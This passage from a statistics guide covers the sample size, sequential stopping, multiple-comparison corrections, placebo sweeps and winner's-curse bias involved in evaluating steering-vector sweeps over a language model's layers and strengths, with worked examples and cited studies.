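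She still needs to know $\sigma_d$, unless she adds prompts until the interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this for a single model's score. It stops collecting answers when a Bayesian interval becomes narrower than a target. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten answers per item, the software would have made between 57% and 97% of the answers unnecessary. The resulting scores differed from those based on all the answers by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

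These savings come from runs of about 2,000 answers, many more than the chosen precision required. Under the same rule, someone starting with five prompts would usually need to collect more.

Stopping when the interval reaches a target width is fairly safe because the width depends on the spread of the differences and not directly on their mean. If the differences are normally distributed, this rule doesn't bias the estimated mean in either direction. However, it tends to stop on samples that happen to have a small spread, so she should run at least 30 or so prompts before first checking the width.

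### Stopping early without inflating false positives

A researcher who sees a promising but non-significant result often adds a few prompts and tests again, repeating this until p falls below 0.05. This is not a valid test, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck, and she stops as soon as she gets one. If steering has no effect and she tests after each of five equal batches, her chance of a false positive is about 14%. With ten batches it is about 19%, and with no limit on the number of prompts she is certain to get a false positive eventually. Card and colleagues call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

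*Group sequential testing* solves the problem by using a stricter threshold at every check. Clinical trials have long used similar methods. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies a version named after the statistician Stuart Pocock to model evaluation. This version uses the same threshold each time, set so that the total risk of a false positive is 5%.

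In the steering example, a researcher who plans two checks scores 36 prompts and stops if p is below 0.029. Otherwise she scores another 36 and tests all 72 at the same threshold. This plan has about 80% power to detect a true effect of 0.4. If the effect is that large, she stops at the first check nearly half the time and uses about 55 prompts on average instead of 64. If steering does nothing, she almost always uses all 72.

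She has to fix the number of checks in advance. The method also assumes that the prompts are independent and that there are enough of them for the mean to be roughly normal, so a first check after five prompts would be risky.

Arviv and colleagues also describe *futility stopping*, where the researcher stops testing because a useful effect has become unlikely. Stopping for this reason cannot create a false positive, so a researcher could use it to drop unpromising cells early, although she would sometimes drop one with a useful effect.

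More flexible methods let her check after every item and stop whenever she likes. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval gives this guarantee only for a single sample size chosen in advance. The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider than ordinary ones at the same sample size.

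*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) applies similar methods to leaderboards. Each new batch of data is another complete run of the same benchmark, so the ranking holds only for that benchmark's questions.

Detecting a small effect still takes many items with any of these methods. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that the number of items saved depends on how different the models are, and that comparing two similar models may take almost the whole benchmark.

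### How often comparisons have been too small

Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that underpowered comparisons were common in research on language processing. They estimated the minimum detectable effect for the tests in GLUE, then a popular collection of benchmarks, and compared it with the average improvement papers reported. On WNLI, which has 147 items, a new model had to beat the best existing model by 5.3 percentage points for the comparison to have 80% power, but the average claimed improvement was 1.7 points. MRPC and SST-2 were also too small, even though each has more than 1,700 items. Most of the larger tests were adequate.

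They also considered a case in which a new model is truly two points better and agrees with the old one on 90% of items. With 500 items, the power is about 25%, and a significant result exaggerates the improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the average exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

Studies using human ratings were even smaller. Among 117 comparisons published at a major conference in 2019, 69% used 100 items or fewer. The most common design had three people rate each item. With 100 items and the rating variance typical of most of the datasets examined, that design had enough power to detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale. On the 1-to-10 scale in the steering example, that would be 1.8 points.

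The models in these studies are long out of date, but evaluations with LLM judges have the same problem. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analyzed 350,000 judgments on four sets of prompts, with scores from 0 to 5. The smallest difference that would count as significant ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points across the sets. The median of 60 improvements he collected from published papers was 0.28 points. These thresholds give only about 50% power because they leave out the 0.84 in the formula above. For 80% power, the true differences would have to be about 1.4 times as large.

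Anand also found a source of error that more items cannot reduce. Judges disagree about which models are better, so part of any difference depends on the choice of judge. With a single judge and unlimited items, the smallest significant difference was still between 0.40 and 1.09 points. That range comes from a panel that included a deliberately weak judge, and the effect was smaller with six current models as judges. It is probably smaller still between a steered model and its baseline, because their answers are more alike. A researcher who wants her result to hold for other judges should still add a second judge before adding hundreds of prompts.

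Current guidance rarely explains how many items to use. Arawjo notes that proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators to report confidence intervals, but that existing recommendations mostly assume large benchmarks. He cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

### Getting by with fewer items

The required number of items depends only on the ratio of $\sigma_d$ to $\delta$, so a better measurement can replace a larger sample.

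The simplest improvement is to use finer scores. Suppose the scores in the steering example follow bell curves with equal spreads, and the researcher converts them to pass or fail with a cutoff halfway between the two means. A true effect of 0.4 points then becomes a difference of about 9 percentage points in the pass rate, and the two versions get different results on about 20% of prompts. Under the formula for pass/fail scores, she would need about 210 prompts instead of 64.

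Allowing fractions of a point helps much less. Rounding to whole points adds about 1/6 to the variance of a difference, so a judge that gave equally reliable fractional scores would reduce the 64 prompts to about 56. In Pilditch's tests, stopping early saved an average of 95% of answers with continuous scores and 73% with right-or-wrong scores. But the two types of score came from different models and benchmarks, so the scale may not explain the whole gap.

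The choice of items can matter more. Suppose steering never changes the score on half of all prompts, perhaps because they leave no room for the behavior. These prompts pull the average effect toward zero. If the average over all prompts is 0.4 and $\sigma_d$ is 1.14, the average on the responsive half is 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. The researcher would need only 28 prompts from that half to detect the effect.

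Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied a related idea across 30 benchmarks. They defined a benchmark's *signal* as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score, and its *noise* as the variation in one model's score between checkpoints near the end of training, relative to that model's average. They used small models to predict which training data would work best for larger ones. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated strongly with how often the predictions were right, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with it.

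Some subsets with fewer than half of a benchmark's questions had a better ratio than the full benchmark and gave better predictions. Replacing accuracy with a finer measure based on the probabilities a model assigns to text also helped. The noise in this ratio comes from training, not from the choice of questions, so the ratio cannot replace $\sigma_d$ in the sample-size formula.

Anand's results show that choosing items this way can backfire. He built a set of prompts by keeping those on which models' scores differed most. This spread the models out more but also made the scores noisier, and the smallest significant difference at 30 items was 1.24 points, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 on three public benchmarks. Such a set helps only if the true differences grow by more than the noise.

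The researcher also has to choose the prompts without using the scores she will analyze. If she keeps the prompts on which the vector seemed to work, she will find an effect even if there is none. Keeping the prompts with the lowest baseline scores can also produce a false effect, because some of those scores were low by chance and new answers would tend to score higher even without steering. She can avoid both problems by using results from other vectors to choose the prompts, or by using a separate set of baseline answers that she then discards. Her conclusion will apply only to prompts of the kind she kept.

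## What changes when many layers and strengths are tried?

The calculations so far assume that the researcher picked the example cell before seeing any scores. In practice she has 110 cells to look through, and a result that would be convincing in a single planned comparison may mean little when it is the best of 110.

### How large real sweeps are

Hundia and colleagues try layers 10 to 31 at strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, which gives 110 combinations. They test each combination on five behaviors in three models, for a total of 1,650 cells in their multiple-choice tests. For free-text answers they compare three ways of building the vector, which adds 4,950 cells. They score each cell on 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 free-text prompts. They choose the best cell on these validation items and report its score on a separate test set of the same size.

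Raj searches in two stages. The first tries every layer at strengths of −1 and +1. The second takes the nine layers around the most responsive one and tries nine strengths from −2 to 2, including 0, the unsteered baseline. Without duplicates, that makes 118 steered combinations of layer and strength for a model with 32 layers and 110 for one with 28. Raj does this for seven behaviors in four models, with 68 to 300 validation items per combination. He fixes the layer and strength before running the final test on new items, and doesn't change them if the result is disappointing.

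In both studies, the final test involves one chosen setting at a time, so it needs no correction for the number of settings tried. Someone who picks the best of 110 combinations of layer and strength on five prompts, then reports the score from the same five prompts, would need to correct for having tried all 110.

Many steering effects are so large that correcting for the number of settings tried would not matter. In Hundia and colleagues' tests, the best setting for one model raised how often it chose a small immediate reward from 24% to 98%. But the best setting for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) in a Llama model raised the score only from 86% to 88%, a difference of one question out of 50.

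### False positives when no cell works

Suppose the vector has no effect in any cell, and the researcher runs a test at the 5% level on each one. On average, 5% of the 110 cells, or 5.5, will be significant. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be

$$1 - 0.95^{110} \approx 0.996$$

This probability is the *family-wise error rate*. Suppose a researcher reports that steering "works at layer 17 with strength 3" because that cell had p = 0.03. This result is almost no evidence that steering works, because nearly every sweep with a useless vector would contain a cell with a p-value that low.

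### Why the cells rise and fall together

The tests are not independent, because every cell uses the same prompts and the same baseline answers. If the baseline had scored one point lower on two of the five prompts by chance, all 110 mean differences would be 0.4 higher.

To see how strong this dependence is, write $A_j$ for the score in cell $j$ and $B$ for the baseline score on the same prompt. Assume that steering does nothing and that each score is the prompt's expected score plus an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected score cancels in the difference $d_j = A_j - B$, and two cells $j$ and $k$ share only the error in $B$:

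$$\text{Var}(d_j) = 2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{Cov}(d_j, d_k) = \text{Var}(B) = \sigma^2, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The differences in any two cells therefore have a correlation of 0.5, even if the cells are at opposite ends of the network.

The expected number of false positives is still 5.5, but they now cluster in some sweeps. With large-sample tests and a correlation of 0.5, about 20% of sweeps would have no false positives, so the family-wise error rate falls from 99.6% to about 80%. But roughly one sweep in 15 would have 20 or more significant cells, almost all in the same direction, which would practically never happen with independent tests. A baseline that scored low by chance can therefore fill a grid with positive cells that look like strong evidence for a vector.

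In real sweeps, the correlation depends on how the vector's effect varies between prompts. Under the variances assumed earlier for the steering example, it would be about 0.28 if two cells affected the prompts in unrelated ways and 0.72 if they affected them in the same way. More baseline answers per prompt lower the correlation. In the simple case, it falls from 1/2 with one answer per prompt to 1/11 with ten.

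### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 110 cells, a cell counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/110, or about 0.00045. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of the chances for the individual cells, so it is at most 5% whether or not the tests are independent.

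*Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee and is never less powerful. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/110, the second with 0.05/109, and so on. She stops at the first one that fails, and only the cells before it are significant. In a large grid where few cells pass, the thresholds hardly change, so the procedure adds little.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the cells declared significant. It compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.05k/110$, finds the largest $k$ that passes, and declares the first $k$ cells significant. The table shows an invented sweep in which the other 104 p-values are all above 0.05:

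| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00045 | 0.00045 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00046 | 0.00091 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.00046 | 0.00136 |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 0.00047 | 0.00182 |
| 5 | 0.0022 | 0.00047 | 0.00227 |
| 6 | 0.0110 | 0.00048 | 0.00273 |

Two cells pass under both the Bonferroni and Holm corrections. Five pass under Benjamini–Hochberg, including the fourth-ranked cell, which misses its own threshold but has a smaller p-value than a cell that meets its threshold.

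Which error rate to control depends on the claim. If the researcher wants to recommend one cell, a single false positive would ruin the result, so she should control the family-wise error rate. If she wants a map of which layers respond to the vector, she can probably tolerate a few false positives.

The false discovery rate is an average over many sweeps, and the shared baseline makes individual sweeps differ a lot from that average. Most might contain no false discoveries while a few contain dozens. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg covers only independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence. If no cell has a real effect, every discovery is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate.

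### What the corrections cost

With only five prompts, a Bonferroni correction makes a significant result almost impossible. A t-test with 4 degrees of freedom needs a $t$ of about 10.6 to reach p = 0.00045, compared with 2.78 for a single planned test. At the example's standard error of 0.51, the mean gain would have to be 5.4 points, but the baseline averages 5.0 on a scale with a maximum of 10, so the largest possible mean gain is 5.0.

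If steering raised all five answers to a perfect 10, the gains would be 6, 4, 5, 3 and 7, with a $t$ of 7.1 and a p-value of 0.002. Multiplying the p-value by 110, which is equivalent to dividing the threshold by 110, gives 0.23, so the result fails the test. The five large gains in an earlier example averaged 3.8 points but were more consistent, with a p-value of 0.0005. Their corrected p-value is 0.058, which is also too high to pass.

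The exact sign-flip test needs at least 13 prompts to reach the corrected threshold, and with 13, every prompt would have to improve. Its smallest possible p-value is 0.00049 with 12 non-zero differences and 0.00024 with 13.

Benjamini–Hochberg helps at $n = 5$ only if many cells do well together. A cell where four prompts gain one point and the fifth stays the same has a t-test p-value of 0.016, and at least 36 of the 110 cells would have to do that well for any of them to count as significant. The sign-flip test can't benefit even then, because with five prompts its p-value is always above 0.05, the most lenient threshold.

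With larger samples, the correction is surprisingly cheap. In the sample-size formula, 3.51 replaces 1.96:

$$n = (3.51 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{1.3}{0.4^2} \approx 154$$

A t-test raises the number of prompts needed per cell to about 160. That is about 2.4 times as many as the researcher would need to detect the same true effect of 0.4 in a cell she had chosen in advance. Doubling the grid to 220 cells would add only 13 prompts per cell. But 160 prompts in each of 110 cells means 17,600 steered answers, compared with 550 in the original sweep.

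### Permutation tests that keep the grid together

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections are valid under any dependence between the tests, but they are stricter than necessary when the tests are positively correlated. In the simple case with a correlation of 0.5 and large samples, Bonferroni's true family-wise error rate is about 3% instead of the intended 5%.

A *maximum-statistic test* uses the data to account for the dependence between cells. The researcher calculates $t$ for every cell and records the largest absolute value. She then flips a coin for each prompt and, if it lands tails, reverses the sign of that prompt's difference in all 110 cells. She recalculates $t$ for every cell, records the new maximum, and repeats the coin flips and recalculation thousands of times. Reversing a prompt's differences together preserves the correlations between cells. The corrected p-value for a cell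 is the share of these maxima, including the original one, that are at least as large as the absolute value of the cell's original $t$.

The saving is modest. In the simple case, the large-sample threshold falls from 3.51 to about 3.32, and the number of prompts needed for 80% power falls from 154 to about 141. The test helps more at small sample sizes, because its smallest possible p-value is $2/2^n$ however many cells there are. It can reach significance with six prompts instead of 13, although one cell's value would have to be much larger than the rest.

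The null hypothesis for this test is that each prompt's whole set of 110 differences was equally likely to come out with every sign reversed. This condition is stronger than the one for a single cell because all 110 differences share one baseline answer. If the model usually scores 3 on a prompt but occasionally scores 8, a baseline score of 8 makes nearly every difference −5. Reversing the signs turns these into +5, which luck in the baseline could not have produced. The test is therefore exact only if the random errors are symmetric, and approximate otherwise.

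The researcher could instead shuffle the condition labels independently within each prompt. Each prompt has 111 scores, one from the baseline and one from each cell. After shuffling all the prompts, she records the largest mean difference between any cell and the relabeled baseline. The null hypothesis is that all 111 conditions have the same distribution of scores on every prompt. This test doesn't require symmetric errors, but every condition must have the same number of answers, so extra baseline answers would invalidate it.

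Label shuffling can give very small p-values with only five prompts, because there are many ways to arrange 111 scores. However, a small p-value only means that the conditions differ somewhere on these particular prompts. A single cell that produces nonsense is enough to make the null hypothesis false, even if no cell improves anything. The test doesn't identify which cell is responsible or measure how the effect would vary on other prompts. Reversing the signs of whole prompts is a better way to test whether a given cell works on prompts of this kind.

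The *Westfall–Young* and *Romano–Wolf* procedures also resample all the tests together, and both control the family-wise error rate. Westfall–Young uses permutations, while the version of Romano–Wolf that Arawjo tests uses a bootstrap. Romano–Wolf works in steps, as Holm's procedure does. Once the strongest result passes, it removes that result and compares the next one with the maximum of those that remain.

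Arawjo compared eleven ways of handling multiple p-values in simulations that tested every pair among 3 to 20 conditions. Romano–Wolf did best with 30 or more items, but its error rate was unstable below about 20. Westfall–Young was much slower, and its error rate sometimes exceeded the intended 5%, reaching 6.9% on pass/fail data with 50 items. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf only when there are at least 30 items and every condition has at least five passes and five failures.

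Below 30 items, he recommends Shaffer's procedure, which improves on Holm's by using logical links between comparisons (if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C). A sweep that compares each cell only with the baseline has no such links, so Shaffer's procedure is identical to Holm's.

When all the confidence intervals should be correct at once, Arawjo recommends the *Šidák correction*, which is nearly the same as Bonferroni. With 110 cells, it would widen the example's interval to about −5.0 to +5.8.

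### The dead salmon

A well-known warning about uncorrected tests comes from neuroscience. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how, in 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis had separately tested each of the thousands of small cubes, called voxels, that make up a brain scan, without correcting for the number of tests.

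The paper repeats the mistake on purpose, using a version of BERT, an older language model, whose learned parameters have all been replaced by random numbers. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and tests a grid of cells, each combining a layer with one of the main directions in which that layer's activations vary. Some cells correlate significantly with whether the review is positive, although the model has learned nothing. The correlations are weak, and according to the paper, they probably wouldn't survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

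A second experiment shows a problem that correcting for multiple tests can't fix. It uses *probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. On 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomized models. According to the paper, much of the information is already present in the representations of individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

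Guessing was the wrong standard of comparison in these experiments, and the unsteered baseline can be wrong too. For example, if any strong enough disturbance makes a model's answers more emotional, a vector meant to add emotion will score higher than the baseline even if its direction is meaningless.

### Placebo sweeps

A *placebo sweep* runs the same grid with random vectors. At each layer, the researcher draws a random direction and scales it to the length of the real vector. She then scores all 110 cells with the same strengths, prompts, baseline answers and judge, and records the best result. After repeating this with $B$ sets of random vectors, she can calculate a p-value with the formula that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives for randomized models:

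$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of placebo sweeps whose best cell is at least as good as the real one})}{B + 1}$$

With $B$ placebo sweeps, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.048 for 20 sweeps, regardless of the number of prompts. The 110 cells need no further correction, provided that each placebo sweep gets the same search as the real one. If the researcher instead picks the best of 110 cells for her vector and then tries random vectors only in that cell, on the same prompts, the real vector has had 110 chances and each placebo only one.

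Raj tested random vectors only at the 109 settings chosen with the real ones. The comparison is fair because the scores came from test items not used to choose the settings. On average, the real vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction, and the random ones shifted it by almost nothing. Raj used 20 random vectors per setting and treats the comparison at individual settings as descriptive. To show significance at a particular setting after a Bonferroni correction for all 109, Raj would have needed at least 2,179 random vectors there.

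A placebo sweep accounts for several problems. If the baseline was unlucky, the placebo cells benefit as much as the real ones. If disturbing the model in any direction raises the score, the placebos raise it too. And because the researcher compares the best cell from each sweep, both results include the luck of picking the best of many cells.

Comparing the real vector with random vectors can't show that the result holds for other prompts. The real vector might happen to suit these five prompts, and more random vectors would only make the comparison on those five more precise. The comparison also can't detect a judge's bias toward something only the real vector adds, such as length or confidence. Nor does it prove that the vector represents the intended concept rather than a related one.

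Vectors of equal length may also disturb the model by different amounts. Raj therefore added a stricter control, adjusting each random vector's strength until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. To test whether any vector made from the same texts would work, another control used the original training examples but randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as showing the behavior. The real vectors did much better than both controls.

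Twenty placebo sweeps on five prompts need 11,000 answers on top of the original 550. For the same total, the researcher could run one sweep with 105 prompts in every cell. The larger sweep is better if she mainly doubts that the effect would hold for new prompts. Placebos are more useful when she already has enough prompts and wants to know whether the direction of the vector matters.

### Choices that nobody counts

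All these corrections take the number of cells in the grid as given, but researchers usually vary more than the grid. They may rewrite the judge's rubric after reading some odd scores, switch to a different measure, or drop a prompt because they decide it didn't really test the behavior.

In the steering example, only prompt 5 got worse. Dropping it raises the mean difference from +0.4 to +0.75 and lowers the t-test's p-value from 0.48 to 0.22. The researcher could easily find a reason to drop it, perhaps that the prompt was ambiguous, and believe it. She would be less likely to look for a reason if prompt 5 had gained a point.

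Turning scores into passes and failures adds another choice, the minimum passing score. Steering raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points if the minimum is 5, 6 or 7, makes no difference if it is 4, and lowers the pass rate by 20 points if it is 3.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths". A researcher may run only one analysis, but they pointed out that her p-value is still too small if she would have made different choices had the scores come out differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a neuroscience study that shows how much such choices can matter. Different research groups analyzed the same brain data to answer the same question and got different results.

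Careful steering studies involve choices of this kind too. Hundia and colleagues discard a cell if too many of its answers are not fluent, because a judge can mistake nonsense for the target behavior. They state the cutoff inconsistently. One version requires more than 28 fluent answers out of 32, while the other excludes a cell if more than four are not fluent, so a cell with exactly 28 fluent answers fails the first and passes the second. They say that few cells were near the limit, but they did not formally test other cutoffs. They also first tried another way of creating training examples, then abandoned it because it suited their behaviors poorly. The paper discloses these decisions, so readers can judge them.

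The simplest protection is to fix the prompts, the rubric, the measure and the rules for excluding data before looking at any steered scores. If the researcher tries alternatives, she can include them in the correction, as long as she has kept a record of everything she tried. Two rubrics and three kinds of vector turn 110 cells into 660 combinations, but this only raises the number of prompts Bonferroni requires from 154 to about 187.

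## How much does the best cell of a sweep overstate the effect?

A correction for multiple tests changes the winning cell's p-value but not its mean difference. If the best of the 110 cells shows +1.4, the researcher will likely report that figure, which is probably too high because most winning cells were partly lucky on the prompts tested. This upward bias is called the *winner's curse*.

### The expected maximum

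Suppose the vector does nothing in any cell, and divide each cell's mean difference by its standard error. If the cells are independent and the differences are roughly normal, this gives $m$ random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that one draw falls below $x$, and $\phi(x)$ for the height of the curve there. The largest draw is below $x$ only if all $m$ of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^m$. Differentiating gives the distribution of the largest draw, and its average is

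$$E[M_m] = \int x \, m\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

The table converts this average to points, using the example's standard error of 0.51:

| Cells tried ($m$) | Expected maximum (standard errors) | In points, independent cells | In points, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| 30 | 2.04 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| 110 | 2.54 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
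| 1,000 | 3.24 | +1.7 | +1.2 |

The last column accounts for the baseline answers that all cells share. With a correlation of 0.5, half the variance in each mean difference is common to every cell. This common part moves all the cells up or down together, so it doesn't affect which one wins, and it averages zero over many sweeps. Only the other half contributes to the bias. Its standard deviation is $0.51 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.36$, so the bias is $2.54 \times 0.36 \approx 0.9$. The best of 110 cells with a correlation of 0.5 therefore overstates the effect about as much as the best of 17 independent cells.

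The bias grows slowly with the size of the grid. Doubling the grid from 110 independent cells to 220 adds only about 0.12 points, while using ten prompts instead of five lowers the bias from 1.3 points to 0.9.

The original +0.4 looks unimpressive given these figures. If the vector had no effect, an average of about 24 of the 110 cells would still show +0.4 or more. If +0.4 were the highest result in the whole grid, it would be lower than the highest result a vector with no effect usually produces.

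The ordinary confidence interval also fails for the best cell of a sweep. If all 110 cells have a true effect of zero, a large-sample 95% interval for the best one would contain zero only 6% of the time if the cells were independent, and 59% of the time if they had a correlation of 0.5.

So far we have assumed that all cells are equally noisy. In a real sweep, strong steering may help some prompts and ruin others, which makes those cells noisier and more likely to have an extreme mean. If half of the cells had twice the standard error of the rest and steering had no effect in any of them, the best-scoring cell would come from the noisy half more than 99% of the time. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of coins. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are unreliable, and the highest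 is 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label gets fewer coins than someone who picks the reliable one.

### Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse

Decision analysts described the same bias two decades ago. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, traces its title to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. They considered an executive who picks the project with the highest estimated value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average be worth less than estimated.

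The bias shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced and whose estimates each have a standard error of 1:

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
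| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave much lower figures for the disappointment, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1. Smith and Winkler attribute the low figures to a simulation error. The wrong figures match what you get if you compare the chosen option's estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen option's own true value.

### Better than baseline, how much better, and the best of all

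Suppose the winning cell shows +1.3, but its true effect is +0.2 and the best cell's true effect is +0.4. The winner is better than the baseline, but its score overstates its own effect by 1.1 points and the best cell's effect by 0.9. The researcher who chooses it loses 0.2 points compared with choosing the best cell.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call the 1.1 the selective winner's curse, the 0.9 the global winner's curse and the 0.2 the *regret*. The regret always equals the selective curse minus the global curse. The paper shows by simulation that a method can do well on one measure and badly on another, so researchers should choose a correction that suits their question.

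For someone who only wants to pick a cell, Berman and colleagues' results support choosing the one with the highest score. To estimate the winner's effect, they recommend cross-fitting (choosing and scoring on different parts of the data, then swapping the parts) when the true differences are zero to moderate, and using the uncorrected score when the differences are large. Corrections tend to make an estimate noisier, so removing the bias may make it impossible to tell whether the winner beats an existing default.

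### Evidence from prompts and leaderboards

The same bias appears when researchers try many prompts and report the best one. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) tested six language models on 16 multiple-choice tasks, using prompts with one, two or four solved examples. This made 288 experiments, and in each they tried up to 200 choices of examples. The best prompt beat the accuracy expected from random guessing in 255 experiments. But in 56 of those (22%), it did no better than the expected score of the best of equally many random guessers.

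With 100 two-choice questions, the best of ten random guessers gets 57.5% right on average. With five such questions, at least one of 110 random guessers gets a perfect score 97% of the time.

Yauney and Mimno also found that the stricter standard better predicted which prompts would beat chance on new questions. But it can be too strict because it assumes independent random guessers. A model's answers under different prompts are usually correlated, so luck raises the best prompt's score less than it raises the best guesser's. A prompt that fails the stricter test might therefore still be slightly better than guessing.

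*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), an August preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, measured how much the best prompt's score overstates its accuracy. It scored more than 100 prompts per task on three text-classification tasks with two small models, then repeatedly picked the best of up to 100 prompts on random sets of 20 to 200 items. The overstatement grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items. In one task, the best of 100 prompts on 100 items appeared 8.8 percentage points more accurate than it was.

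The preprint estimates that its 105 to 111 prompts were so correlated that they behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. It says this correlation inflates the bias, but fewer effective draws should reduce it. With 100 items, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 5 percentage points, so the best of 3.5 independent and equally good prompts would be overstated by less than 5 points, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 8.8. The finding that the bias exists is more convincing than the estimate of the effective number of independent prompts.

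The top score on a leaderboard is biased upward, like the best cell of a sweep, because it is chosen for being the highest. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this bias at 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which had scores for 173 models on 500 software tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated bias was 0.9 points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated bias.

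*The Leaderboard Lottery* reports that the model in first place is often not the best one. In simulations based on data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the reported winner was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. When many models are almost equally good, picking the wrong one sacrifices little performance. A researcher choosing between neighboring layers may be in the same position.

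### Held-out items

The simplest remedy is to choose the cell on one set of prompts and measure its effect on a *held-out* set, which played no part in the choice. Any luck the cell had on the first set does not carry over, so its mean difference on the held-out prompts is unbiased and the ordinary interval applies.

AxBench chooses each concept's steering strength from 14 candidates using five instructions, then scores it on the other five. The judge gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it shows the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. With only five instructions, one incoherent answer can therefore decide which strength is chosen.

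Without the held-out half, averaging over 500 concepts would have mostly canceled the random errors but not the winner's curse, which biases every concept's score upward. If all 14 strengths were equally good and their errors independent, each concept's reported score would be too high by about 1.7 standard errors on average, and the average over all 500 would be too high by the same amount.

Splitting the data leaves fewer items for measuring the effect and fewer for choosing the strength, so the chosen strength is more often a poor one. AxBench's scores are fair estimates for the strengths it selects, but they probably understate what each method could achieve at its best strength.

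### Why new answers to the same prompts are not enough

Rerunning a suspicious winning cell on the same five prompts with new random seeds is only a partial replication, because it removes only the luck in sampling the answers. The cell may also have won because its vector happened to suit those five prompts, and that advantage will remain in the rerun.

The variances assumed earlier for the steering example show how much remains. They were 0.58 for real differences in the effect between prompts, and 0.36 each for the randomness in the steered and baseline answers. Suppose the average effect is zero in every cell and the cells affect the prompts in unrelated ways. The shared baseline does not influence which cell wins, so the variance that matters is $0.58 + 0.36 = 0.94$. The expected score of the winner is

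$$2.54 \times \sqrt{0.94/5} \approx 1.10$$

On average, the prompts account for $0.58/0.94$, or 62%, of this. If the researcher reruns the winning cell with new answers to the same prompts for both conditions, she should expect about +0.68, even though its true effect is zero. Averaging a hundred such reruns would reduce the noise from the answers but leave the error from the prompts unchanged.

The bias would be smaller if the cells affected the prompts in similar ways, because all the cells would benefit from the same easy prompts. Neighboring layers probably do behave somewhat alike. But the only way to measure how much of the winning score came from the choice of prompts is to test the winning cell on new ones.

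### Repeated splitting

A single split wastes data, and its result depends on which items fall in which half. Cross-fitting uses every item both to choose a cell and to score one. With ten prompts, the researcher chooses a cell on the first five and scores it on the last five, then does the reverse and averages the two scores. If she chooses a different cell each time, the average estimates how well her method of choosing works with five prompts, not how well any one cell works.

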